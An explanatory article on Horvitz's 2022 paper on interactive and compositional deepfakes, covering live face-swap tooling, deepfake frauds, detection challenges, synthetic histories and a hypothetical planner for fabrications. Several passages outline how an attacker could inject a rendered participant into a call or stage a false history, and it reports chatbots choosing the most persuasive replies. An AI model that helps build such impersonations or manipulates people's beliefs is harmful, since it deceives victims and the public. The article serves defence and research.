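# Eric Horvitz's "On the Horizon: Interactive and Compositional Deepfakes" (2022)

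## What the paper is and how Horvitz came to write it

"On the Horizon: Interactive and Compositional Deepfakes" is a short 2022 paper by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, about two kinds of deception that he expected advances in AI to make practical. Until then, people had made deepfakes as single videos or voice recordings, finished before anyone saw or heard them. Horvitz expected live impersonations that respond to the people they are talking to, which he called interactive deepfakes. He also expected planned sets of fabrications, placed among real events to support one false story, which he called compositional deepfakes. He wrote that without defences, the two threatened to move society closer to a "post-epistemic world, where fact cannot be distinguished from fiction".

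A deepfake is realistic audio, images or video, made with machine learning, that falsely depicts people or events. Synthetic media is a wider term for any media that AI has generated or altered, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Horvitz sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably, and *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a survey of scholarly definitions, includes authors who apply the word "deepfake" to invented customer reviews and to artificial ECG traces used in place of real patients' data.

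Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to sway opinion, not by honest mistake. Horvitz (2021) gives a similar definition in *Critical attention required on the increasing sophistication and scope of disinformation*, his introduction to a chapter of Microsoft's yearly security report. Content provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was edited. In the form Horvitz favours, the publisher signs that record cryptographically so that a viewer's software can detect tampering. He had worked on provenance for more than three years before he wrote "On the Horizon", and much of the paper's argument follows from that work.

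### A forecast for a conference

Horvitz first posted the paper online on 5 September 2022. It then appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Multimodal Interaction (ICMI), an Association for Computing Machinery meeting held in Bengaluru, India, that November. The paper was in the conference's "Blue Sky" track. ICMI's *Call for Long, Short, and Blue Sky Papers* (2022) asked for new visions, argued rigorously in at most seven pages excluding references, and encouraged authors to present "high-risk controversial ideas". The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range research ideas in computing, sponsored the track and announced Horvitz's paper as the first-prize winner. Second place went to a "centennial vision" of virtual spaces shared between planets, which shows how speculative the track's papers could be.

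The paper makes a forecast and argues for it. Horvitz took techniques that other researchers had published separately, argued that someone could combine them, and listed possible defences. He did not build an interactive deepfake or measure how many people would believe a compositional one. The paper reports no experiment, so there is no result to replicate, but readers can still check whether the techniques existed in 2022 and whether anyone has combined them since.

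He chose his audience deliberately. Researchers in multimodal interaction study how machines can combine speech, gaze, gesture and facial expression when interacting with people. The conference theme that year was embodied conversational agents, characters with a face or body that can hold a conversation. A program that can nod, pause and let the other person speak at the right moments is a better assistant, but it is also better at impersonating people.

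Horvitz belonged to this community. He asks his readers to watch for abuses of "our models, data, results, and technologies", and his own work is among the research he expected others to misuse. His references include a 2011 paper that he and Dan Bohus presented at the same conference series, on how a machine should decide whose turn it is in a conversation with several people. They also include a 2022 study by Maarten Sap, Horvitz and others of how imagined stories differ in their flow from remembered ones. He names that study as a possible aid to adversarial generative explanation, his term for hypothetical software that would search for the most persuasive false explanation of events and plan the fabrications to support it.

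He also claims that computer scientists at the frontier are "uniquely qualified" to anticipate scientific innovations. This claim is more convincing for live impersonation, where the open problems in 2022 were largely technical, than for false histories. Whether people believe a false history depends on psychology and politics as much as on rendering, and for that subject Horvitz relies on research by people outside his field into propaganda and persuasion.

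### The provenance work, 2019 to 2021

Horvitz traces his involvement with deepfakes to the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019. In "A promising step forward on disinformation" (Microsoft, February 2021), he recalls watching several deepfakes of political leaders there with the director of a major news organisation, who then asked him directly what could be done. Horvitz had arranged the meeting to discuss Microsoft's Defending Democracy Program, so elections were part of the subject from the start.

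Soon afterwards he sketched an answer on the back of an envelope. It combined a watermark to tag the content, strong security, and a way to store and track a publisher's legitimate changes. He recruited Microsoft colleagues in signal processing and security, among them Henrique Malvar, Paul England, Cédric Fournet and Manuel Costa, and asked them whether a system could guarantee that the pixels on a viewer's screen properly represent the light that fell on the camera's sensor. Horvitz called this "glass-to-glass" authentication. A file would pass or fail depending on whether someone had changed it beyond the normal adjustments of production and transmission. The team spent hours at a whiteboard proposing schemes and attacking them, and the design that survived became AMP, short for Authentication of Media via Provenance.

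Such a scheme works only if publishers adopt it. In 2020 Microsoft joined the BBC, CBC Radio-Canada and *The New York Times* in Project Origin, an effort to develop provenance tracking for news. In February 2021 Microsoft, the BBC, Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write an open technical standard. C2PA's founding announcement, *Technology and Media Entities Join Forces to Create Standards Group*, quotes Horvitz as Project Origin's executive sponsor. The coalition released its specification in January 2022.

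During the same years, Horvitz wrote about disinformation more broadly. Two months before the American presidential election, Burt and Horvitz (2020) announced two technologies, along with public education and partnerships, in Microsoft's *New steps to combat disinformation*. They cited Microsoft-supported research in which Jacob Shapiro of Princeton counted 96 foreign influence campaigns against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019. They presented the new measures alongside Microsoft's tools for protecting voting and securing election campaigns.

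The 2021 chapter introduction is closer to the later paper. In it, Horvitz described three developments: propagandists were using social media and search engines to run and refine their campaigns, deepfake tools had become widely available, and AI could profile individuals and groups to target them with personalised falsehoods. He called these "troubling separately and in synergy". The planning software he imagined in 2022 is an example of that synergy, because it would use psychological models to choose its fabrications. In 2021 he proposed media literacy, support for journalism, detection and provenance as remedies. The 2022 paper includes all four and adds others, including identity checks during live calls, regulation and red-teaming (attacking one's own proposals to find their weaknesses).

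### The Senate testimony and the Deepfake Task Force Act

On 3 May 2022, Horvitz testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Horvitz, 2022), is mostly about hacking and the defence of computer systems. Its last part, on "malign information operations", covers much of the September paper's material in a page or two.

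He began with the war in Ukraine, where someone had circulated a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appearing to call for surrender. People were also dismissing real images of atrocities as fakes, an example of the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. He expected "the persuasive interleaving of deepfakes with unfolding events in the world", which he later called compositional deepfakes. He also expected impostors in teleconferences with natural head movements, expressions and speech, at first controlled by a human and perhaps later conversing on their own. The extended deadline for Blue Sky papers fell seven weeks after the hearing. In the paper he named the two categories, described the planning software and developed the defences at greater length.

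In the testimony, Horvitz also explains why he has faith in provenance. His team had started from the assessment that in the long term neither people nor AI would reliably tell fact from machine-made fiction. If that is right, detection will eventually fail, and it is better to certify what is real. This argument depends heavily on a forecast. Horvitz was also recommending a technology that he had helped to invent and that his employer was promoting. That does not make the recommendation wrong, and he has not presented provenance as sufficient by itself.

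One of his requests to the senators was that Congress "Enact the Deepfake Task Force Act", a bill that Rob Portman, a Republican, had introduced with Gary Peters, a Democrat, in July 2021. According to ProPublica's *Deepfake Task Force Act* (2021), it would have required the Department of Homeland Security, in coordination with the White House science office, to set up a temporary task force of government and outside members to address digital forgeries. It would not have banned anything. The bill's last recorded action came on 24 May 2022, three weeks after the hearing, when it reached the Senate's calendar and became eligible for a vote. LegiScan's *US SB2559* (2021) lists it as having died in the chamber.

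### Elections and disinformation after the paper

Horvitz (2024) wrote about provenance again in *Together* on 9 February 2024, just after OpenAI, Meta and Google announced that they would join the C2PA effort. He compared signed provenance to the wax seal on an envelope and recommended pairing it with invisible watermarks, which can survive some alterations, such as screenshots, and can point a viewer back to the provenance record. He acknowledged that attackers can defeat watermarks too, and wrote that no single solution exists.

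One week later, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The public accounts do not show that Horvitz took part. Microsoft's announcement, *Meeting the moment* (2024), was written by its president, Brad Smith, who also speaks for the company in the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024). Neither source mentions Horvitz. In the announcement, Smith recommends the C2PA standard, invisible watermarks and fingerprints (short codes computed from a file and matched against a database), and Horvitz had proposed all three kinds of tool in the 2022 paper. His influence on the accord's technical content was indirect at most, since many other people had worked on the same methods by then.

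The accord was voluntary, and the companies promised "reasonable precautions", according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The accord was also narrower than Horvitz's warning, covering only audio, video and images that fake candidates, election officials and other important election figures, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. A compositional deepfake about an invented atrocity abroad could sway an election and still fall outside that definition.

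Smith again represented Microsoft when the Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing in September 2024 on foreign threats to that year's elections. His written testimony was *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (2024). Horvitz's later posts on Microsoft's policy blog are on other subjects (shared computing for researchers in January 2024 and biosecurity in June 2026), but provenance has stayed on the company's agenda and was the subject of a Microsoft report in 2026.

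### How others received it

The trade press covered the paper in September 2022, mostly by restating it. VentureBeat summarised its two categories of deepfake and its proposed defences, and collected reactions from Twitter. Davis Blalock, a researcher at the AI company MosaicML, illustrated interactive deepfakes with the example of a scammer who calls someone's grandmother while looking and sounding exactly like a relative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, called public awareness "critical to staying ahead of the foreseeable harms". Biometric Update pointed out in *Microsoft’s Horvitz says it will take more than code* that several of the remedies depend on people reading the news more critically.

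Only The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher describes two new deepfake methods and their risks* added much of a technical caveat. It said that face-swapping systems of the time stopped being convincing when the person turned their head or made a strong expression. TechRadar's *Microsoft chief warns more deepfake threats could be coming soon*, which drew on VentureBeat, ended by telling readers to be careful when a relative calls from abroad asking for rent money. The advice is sensible, but it presents a paper mainly about propaganda as one about fraud. None of these reports quotes anyone who disagreed with Horvitz.

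Boucher (2023) writes in *compositional deepfakes synthetic histories hyperreal storytelling* that he came across the idea of compositional deepfakes through a remark Horvitz had made to *The Atlantic*. He had not yet read the paper, but he recognised the kind of fiction he had been producing himself, and had by then produced 69 books of it.

Scholars have taken up the paper unevenly. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) cites it, but some researchers use the plainer term "real-time deepfakes" rather than "interactive deepfakes". Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) use the plainer term in *Discussion Paper*, as does *DF-Captcha*, a proposal for testing suspicious callers that appeared in August 2022, a month before Horvitz posted his paper. Security researchers were therefore already working on live impersonation, and Horvitz did more to publicise that danger than to discover it.

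The compositional half of the paper is more distinctive, and similar ideas appear in later work. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) has a section headed "Synthetic History", Horvitz's term for the false account that a compositional deepfake builds. The section describes how an autocratic government could use generated pictures to rewrite its own past and prepare its population for war. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a similar concept, "synthetic reality", in which fabricated content, false identities and responsive conversation reinforce one another until a whole setting seems credible to someone inside it. It treats the live impostor and the false history as layers of one deception, while Horvitz had treated them as separate classes of deepfake.

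## Interactive deepfakes: how live impersonation works and whether it can be recognised

To impersonate someone in a video call, a system has to animate a copy of their face, speak in their voice, match the face to the voice, and join the conversation at the right moments. By 2022 researchers had working versions of the first three, but timing the conversation was still largely a research problem.

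### The parts of a live impersonation

Live impersonation begins with a person in front of a camera, whom Horvitz calls the source actor. Software tracks the actor's head position, mouth and expression and applies them to a rendered face of the target, the person the actor is impersonating. Face2Face, a prototype that Justus Thies and colleagues presented in 2016, did this in real time on an ordinary PC, and its targets included well-known politicians.

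The actor can also supply the speech, which voice conversion renders in the target's voice. Researchers had shown this working in real time more than a decade before Horvitz's paper. Software can instead generate speech from text, and by 2018 a system could clone a voice for this purpose from a few samples. This method needs no actor, so software can also supply the words.

Neural voice puppetry, which Thies and others published in 2020, animates a face from audio, so it doesn't need an actor's mouth movements to copy. It predicts the expressions that the person being impersonated would make while speaking, then renders a photorealistic face making them. Horvitz reports a processing time of 5 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Video at 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame, so this step could easily keep up with a live call.

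Conversation is harder to automate. In a meeting of several people, a participant has to work out who is speaking to whom, and whether a speaker has finished or only paused. People do this without thinking, but a program has to predict it from voices, gaze and posture. The 2011 paper by Bohus and Horvitz studied this problem. An impostor who answers a question meant for someone else will arouse suspicion even if the face is convincing.

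Horvitz expected toolkits that would "soon" combine these parts, and for the face they now exist. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, describe two that anyone can download. DeepFaceLive applies a trained model of one person's face to a webcam stream, and its users share ready-made models of public figures. FaceFusion needs no such training and works from reference photographs. An attacker can send the output of either into a call through a virtual camera, which is software that other programs treat as an ordinary webcam. Both tools replace only the face of the person on camera, so the attacker has to find someone who resembles the target. Firc and colleagues matched their volunteers to targets by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably spoils the illusion.

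### Who controls the impostor

In the simplest arrangement, a human actor speaks and moves throughout the call. The actor can answer any question as well as their knowledge of the target allows, but can impersonate only one person at a time.

Full automation removes that limit. Horvitz starts with behaviour that needs almost no understanding, such as an avatar that says hello and goodbye, looks at whoever is speaking, and nods, laughs or applauds when the others do. He then describes prepared replies to triggers, such as a call for a vote or a request for an opinion. A more capable system would follow the discussion and decide when to interject. Horvitz called the dialogue software of 2022 "rudimentary". Conversational AI has improved a lot since then, so full automation is now easier than he assumed.

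Horvitz also describes a hybrid in which software handles the nodding and pleasantries, and alerts a human actor on standby when the conversation becomes complicated or the other participants seem confused. The actor then takes over the face and voice. In principle, one actor could cover several calls this way.

In one of the paper's examples, Horvitz suggests that an attacker could slip a rendering into a live meeting just long enough to vote on a proposal, which would take very little conversation. He gives the idea only one sentence, but the steps are easy to imagine. The attacker prepares a rendering of one committee member and the room behind them, then swaps it in for the member's real video shortly before the vote. The rendering looks attentive, nods with the others, and says yes when the chair calls for votes. The attacker then restores the real video.

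The impersonation is brief, so the other members have little to examine. But Horvitz does not explain how the attacker would gain control of the member's video, or what the real member would be doing at the time. A member who was still listening would hear the false vote and object. The attack would work better if the member had stepped away or the attacker had cut their connection. Even then, the minutes would probably reveal the false vote, but this would help only if the committee had not yet acted on the result.

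The paper also describes impersonations aimed at the public. An attacker could stage an explosion behind the impostor and have the impostor react, fake a leader's injury in the middle of a call, or make a dead leader appear alive and in command.

### The argument that detection will fail

Horvitz bases his case for provenance on the premise, which also appears in his Senate testimony, that "neither pattern recognition techniques nor humans will be able to reliably recognize deepfakes".

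His argument for this premise relies on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a sample, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator, D, receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x is real. Training adjusts D to make the following quantity as large as possible, and G to make it as small as possible:

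E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is an average over real samples and the second an average over generated ones. Horvitz describes the contest in words and leaves out the mathematics, but the result that supports him is short. Let r(x) be the probability density of a sample x in the real material and g(x) its density in the generator's output. For each x, the discriminator does best by maximising r(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

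D(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + g(x))

If a picture is three times as likely to occur in the real material as in the generator's output, the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 3/4. The generator does best when its output has the same distribution as the real material, so that g(x) = r(x) for every input. The formula then gives D(x) = 1/2, which is no better than chance. No other detector or person could do better from the sample alone, because there would be no statistical difference between real and generated material.

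That result assumes an ideal case, in which the networks can represent any function, data is unlimited, and training reaches the optimum. Real generators have limited capacity, learn from limited data, and stop training when the results look good enough. A real discriminator may also output values near 1/2 because it is too weak to find the differences that remain. A different detector might still find them, especially if it examines information the discriminator never received, such as movement from one frame to the next. Horvitz's argument therefore establishes only that a generator can fool the detector used in training, which is much easier than fooling every detector.

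Many deepfakes come from other methods. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, list two: autoencoders, which compress a face into a short code and rebuild it, and diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Neither needs a discriminator, so the formula does not directly apply to them. Attackers can still alter a finished fake until a particular detector accepts it, which Bray and colleagues call an evasion attack. Evasion attacks give Horvitz a better argument than the one he used because they work with fakes made by any method, but they support only the weaker conclusion that attackers can eventually beat any detector they can study.

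### How well people and software recognise recorded fakes

Bray and colleagues tested whether people could recognise faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN. They showed each of 280 participants 20 pictures of faces, drawn at random from 50 real and 50 generated ones. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 30% to 85%, and on one picture in five they did worse than chance. Three of the four groups received help in spotting fakes, but none of them did significantly better than the group that received no help. Participants were confident in both their right and wrong answers.

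So people could still see some difference, contrary to the theoretical limit, but not enough to rely on when money is at stake. The study is from 2022, and generators have improved since. A fake may be easier to recognise on a call, because an employee may know how a colleague talks and moves, while the participants saw only still pictures of strangers. But the participants also knew that some of the pictures were fake, and a fraud victim has no such warning, which may make recognition harder.

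Detection software has a different weakness. It learns the traces that particular tools leave, such as a seam where the new face meets the old one, so it often misses fakes made with tools it wasn't trained on. As evidence, Firc and colleagues cite tests across several collections of deepfakes and a 2025 benchmark built from fakes that circulated in 2024. This differs from the failure that the GAN argument predicts, because the traces may still be there, and a detector trained on the new tool might find them until attackers change tools again.

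### Frauds by video and telephone

The best-known fraud by deepfake video call probably used pre-recorded video rather than live impersonation. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of a British engineering firm, later named by Fortune (2024) as Arup, joined a video conference with fakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. No other participant was real. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million. Police superintendent Baron Chan said that the fraudsters had recorded the videos beforehand and that the fakes did not converse with the victim, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported. Chan believed the fraudsters had downloaded real videos and added false voices, according to Tech Monitor. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that Hong Kong's security secretary also described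 a "pre-recorded video conference" to legislators.

In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, Chan explains how such a fraud can work without conversation. Scammers say they are very busy, give their instructions and leave at once, so the victim never gets to ask anything. Firc and colleagues, among others, still cite the Arup case as an example of live impersonation, and use it to show that the threat from real-time face swaps is real.

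A case in Singapore in May 2026 is harder to classify. According to the Singapore Police Force (2026), the victim signed a non-disclosure agreement and then joined a Zoom call that appeared to include Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other local and foreign officials. The scammers then contacted him on WhatsApp, and he transferred at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million). The pretext was funding connected with the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Malay Mail (2026) reports that another scammer, posing as a lawyer, would follow up after such calls.

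Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, recounts that the fake prime minister thanked the victim for his time, but this could have been recorded in advance. ASEAN TechSec's *Singapore Police detail deepfake Zoom scam impersonating senior government officials* reports that, according to the police, parts of the call had been edited with deepfake technology. This suggests that the scammers prepared at least part of the footage beforehand, but it doesn't establish whether any of the fakes answered the victim live.

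A fraud in February 2026 against Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, seems more likely to have involved live interaction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction by telephone. The bank sent €95 million abroad and later recovered roughly €53 million. Confirming a large transaction by telephone would be hard without some exchange, but Reuters does not describe the conversation or say how the fraudsters produced the voice. The year before, fraudsters had imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo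 Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which he later got back.

In all three of the larger frauds, the fraudsters relied heavily on written messages and used the call mainly to make them believable. The impostor needed to say little, and only for a short time. These cases are closer to Horvitz's example of a brief vote than to his example of an automated participant that can follow a whole meeting.

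### Challenging the caller

Horvitz proposed that meetings adopt authenticity challenges, which he described as "required tests of competency and knowledge", but he did not design one. The investor-education body IFEC (2025) passes on some everyday versions from the Hong Kong police, who suggest asking the caller to make particular gestures on camera, switch to another language, or use a code word agreed in advance.

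Asking a caller to make a gesture tests the rendering software, while asking for a code word tests whether the caller knows a secret. Switching language tests the actor or program behind the face, but this is much less useful now that AI systems speak many languages. Questions about private knowledge should remain useful for longer, unless the attacker has been reading the target's email.

A live face swap copies the actor's movements, so checking that a caller turns their head on request doesn't reveal the fake. Researchers instead ask for movements that are difficult to render and look for the resulting errors. DF-Captcha proposed this method in 2022, and a later project called GOTCHA tested it on recordings of 47 people.

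Firc and colleagues tested this in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and with someone else's face in the other 72, using DeepFaceLive for half of those 72 and FaceFusion for the rest. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then did five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling, or covering the mouth with a hand. A detector that had not been trained on either tool scored the video.

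The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.878 on the seconds of sitting still and 0.988 on the average across all the actions. The actions brought a large improvement, but they also supplied more footage, and the study had no equally long period of sitting still for comparison. No single type of action scored above 0.943 against either tool, so some of the gain may come from the extra footage.

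Covering part of the face, a popular test, made FaceFusion harder to detect, lowering the score from 0.910 when volunteers sat still to 0.840. This is probably because the researchers had switched on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands visible in front of the false face, though they did not repeat the test with the feature off. Turning the head worked better, with scores of 0.927 against DeepFaceLive and 0.943 against FaceFusion, but six volunteers are too few to rule out that head turns made no difference.

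Delay was a further clue. A typical action took 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive, partly because the software needs time to process the video. Delay alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. It would be less reliable on an ordinary call, where a bad connection can also add a second.

The complete system, which combined the detector's scores with a check that the volunteer had finished each action in time, classified 94.4% of sessions correctly. It missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. If it rejected genuine callers at the same rate in everyday use, and one caller in a thousand were fake, it would reject about 111 genuine callers for every fake one. The results are limited to video, two tools and volunteers from one broad ethnic group.

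Even so, they count against the strong version of Horvitz's premise. A detector that had not been trained on these tools did far better than chance against them in 2026, and a live call gave it more evidence than a finished clip would have. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) propose another kind of evidence that only a call provides. Their software has access to what is on the caller's screen, so it can estimate from the caller's eyes which part of it they are looking at.

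Challenges help only if someone issues them, and few people will ask a prime minister to turn sideways and cover one eye. An organisation would need to make the test routine, so that asking for it implied no suspicion. Confirming a request by another route would need to be routine too. Fideuram's chairman received a confirming call, but it came from the fraudsters. He would have been safer ringing the lawyer himself, on a number he already had.

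Horvitz also proposed multifactor authentication for meetings, which would require participants to prove their identity in more than one way before joining, for example with a password and a registered phone. That could keep an impostor out of a company's own meeting. It would have done little for the victims in Hong Kong and Singapore, because the scammers had invited them to the calls and controlled who else could join. A check at the start also wouldn't stop the attacker in Horvitz's voting example, who replaces a member's video after the real member has logged in. To prevent that, the committee would have to check identities again when it voted.

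## Compositional deepfakes: fabricated events arranged into a false history

Unlike an interactive deepfake, which has to convince people only for the length of a call, a compositional deepfake has to stay believable for weeks or years beside real events that anyone can look up. Its creator therefore chooses fabrications that fit those events and one another.

### How the false history fits around real events

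Horvitz explains the plan with a timeline that starts from two real events. The propagandist makes two deepfakes and dates them between those events, as if recorded at the time. Afterwards, the propagandist stages another real-world event to complete the story, then revises the history based on how people react, adding fabrications anywhere on the timeline.

In an invented example, a minister visits a dam in March, and the dam fails in June for unrelated reasons. A propagandist who wants to blame the minister forges a recording of a private conversation about the dam, dated April, and a video of a meeting with an engineer, dated May. In July the propagandist arranges a burglary at the engineer's office that looks like an attempt to destroy evidence. Together, the forgeries and the burglary make the visit and the failure look like parts of a sabotage plot.

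The sabotage story is a synthetic history. The propagandist might write different versions of it for different groups and test them on a few people before releasing them widely. They might also plant several versions somewhere obscure in advance, then promote whichever one suits later events and delete the rest. Some plans need to work only briefly, because the propagandist will have got what they wanted before anyone exposes the fakes.

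Horvitz expects compositional deepfakes to persuade people because a tailored story may explain events better than the truth does, a possibility he calls "not hard to imagine". True accounts often include coincidences and gaps, while someone who invents a story after the events can give each event a purpose.

Bayes's rule, which he does not use here, shows why several fakes could do more than one:

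odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | story true) / P(evidence | story false)

Suppose a reader puts the odds of sabotage at 1 to 50 after hearing about the visit and the failure. They then hear the recording and judge that it is 20 times more likely to exist if the story is true than if it is false. The odds rise to 20 to 50, a probability of about 29%. If the video is equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 400 to 50, a probability of about 89%. But the second step assumes that the two items are independent. If one person forged both, the video adds almost no evidence. A set of fakes is therefore most dangerous to people who don't suspect that one person made them all.

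### The claim about American biolabs in Ukraine

Horvitz gives only one real case in this part of the paper, the false claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were connected to biological weapons. He took it from Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine*, a June 2022 report on the early months of the war. An American living in Moscow made the claim in an English-language show that appeared on YouTube on 29 November 2021, and hardly anyone noticed. On 24 February 2022, as Russian tanks crossed the border, ten news sites that Russia controlled or influenced simultaneously published stories citing "last year's report". Within two weeks, more than 300 Russian-sponsored sites had promoted the claim.

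The earlier date helped because anyone who looked up the claim would find a version older than the invasion, and might conclude that Russia hadn't just invented it as an excuse. Horvitz presents this only as an example of pre-positioning, and neither he nor Microsoft reports that anyone used a deepfake.

The evidence of coordination in February is stronger than the evidence of planning in November. Microsoft treats the YouTube show as the start of the operation, but DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, traces claims about the laboratories to 2009 in *Ukrainian biolabs* (2025) and finds large revivals in 2016 and 2020. Ukraine's security service publicly denied the story in May 2020, according to Snopes' *Ukraine, US Biolabs, and an Ongoing Russian Disinformation Campaign* (2022). Propagandists who repeat a claim for years will always have an old version to cite, whether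 or not anyone planted it for that purpose.

The story was also partly true. The United States does work with Ukraine on biological threats, under a programme that PolitiFact says began in 1991 to deal with weapons left in the former Soviet republics. A Twitter user with the handle @WarClandestine helped Russia by spreading a version of the story on the day of the invasion, and others kept sharing it after Twitter suspended the account. Michigan Public (2022) reported that American conspiracy theorists can often spread such stories far more effectively than Russia's own operations.

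Propagandists have since revised the history much as Horvitz predicted, though apparently by hand. DFRLab found that in 2024 they claimed the United States had moved most of the work to Africa. Within days or weeks of a bomb killing Igor Kirillov, the Russian general who had promoted that claim, Telegram channels suggested that he had died for exposing the laboratories. His death was real, so they could add it to the story without forging anything.

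Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, revived the subject in June 2026 when she announced "new evidence" that the US had funded more than 120 biolabs in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found that the documents behind the announcement mentioned neither the 120 laboratories nor American funding. An announcement by a senior American official probably gives the story more authority than a forged video could.

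### Software that would plan the history

People can compose a synthetic history by hand, but software that Horvitz called adversarial generative explanation (AGE) would help them or do it for them. The user would give it a list of recent events, a production budget, a time horizon and a goal, such as making a population believe that a government caused a disaster. The user could also require the story to include specific people taking certain actions.

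The system would then generate false causal explanations of the real events and search through combinations of deepfakes and staged events that might support them. A simulator built from psychological models of the audience would estimate how persuasive each combination is. The system would output one or more plans, each listing the fabrications to make and where they belong on the timeline. In a smaller version, which Horvitz calls "causal in-painting", the system would look for a single missing event that would make a false story plausible, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture.

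In symbols (not Horvitz's), let S(p) be the simulator's estimate of how persuasive plan p is, and c(p) its cost. The system looks for the plan with the highest S(p) whose c(p) is within the budget. Language models can already propose any number of stories, so the hard part is estimating persuasiveness accurately. If the simulator makes errors, a search over thousands of plans will tend to pick ones the simulator overrates, and a wider search can make this worse. Testing the plan on real people would correct some of the errors, but it would also give someone a chance to expose the plan early.

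Horvitz cites research on the possible parts of AGE to argue that it is feasible. This research includes programs that infer the likely consequences of an action or how a person will feel about it, and psychological studies of propaganda. He doesn't show that anyone can combine these into a forecast of what a population will believe.

### The dispute over whether better fakes matter

In The Atlantic's *Conspiracy Theories Have a New Best Friend* (2023), the journalist Matteo Wong asked sceptics about Horvitz's idea. Horvitz told him that propagandists used to try things out by intuition, and that "iterating faster, with more surgical precision on manipulating minds, is a new thing". He also stressed how easily someone could now generate convincing material and post several events onto a timeline.

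Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, replied that people had said the same about the internet. He had found no evidence that belief in conspiracy theories had risen with the use of social media, or even during the pandemic. He thinks people accept a theory because it suits their politics or existing beliefs, or because it comes from a source they trust. Horvitz's paper cites a book by Uscinski and Joseph Parent to support the idea that conspiracy theories spread when a society seems to be in crisis. That idea fits Uscinski's position at least as well as Horvitz's, since it ties belief more to people's circumstances than to the quality of the evidence.

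Alice Marwick, who studies media, objected to the emphasis on technology. She argued that people who worry only about a faked video of a politician confessing to a crime ignore why such a lie would resonate. The biolabs story supports her argument, because it spread widely without a deepfake, two years into a pandemic that many people already blamed on a laboratory.

Wong himself came up with the article's best-known scenario, in which operatives prepare for the 2024 American election with invented election officials, fake videos of ballot-stuffing and false news stories, all supporting a claim that the vote had been stolen. He also imagined a store of backdated stories about laboratories tinkering with bird flu, ready for use if the virus began to spread among people. Russia's defence ministry later made a similar claim, saying it had found a deadly strain in a US-funded laboratory in Ukraine's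 Kherson region. DFRLab reported in February 2025 that this claim had not gone viral.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, made the fullest case against the general fear. They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, because there is already plenty of it and most people see very little. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance. They also cited evidence that tailoring political messages to individuals has small effects, but acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies.

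Their argument about exposure is strong for large numbers of easily made fakes on obscure sites, but weaker for a story that reaches people through officials or mainstream news, as the biolabs claim eventually did. They also set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people and then misleading them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023.

### What experiments with chatbots have found since

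In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built something close to one part of AGE. In experiments with 76,977 British adults, chatbots argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

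This increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points with open-source chatbots and by about 0.6 points with commercial ones, so software can predict persuasion well enough to improve on a chatbot's ordinary replies. But choosing a reply in a nine-minute conversation is much easier than planning events over months. The model also learned from tens of thousands of measured reactions, and nobody has a comparable record of how populations respond to synthetic histories.

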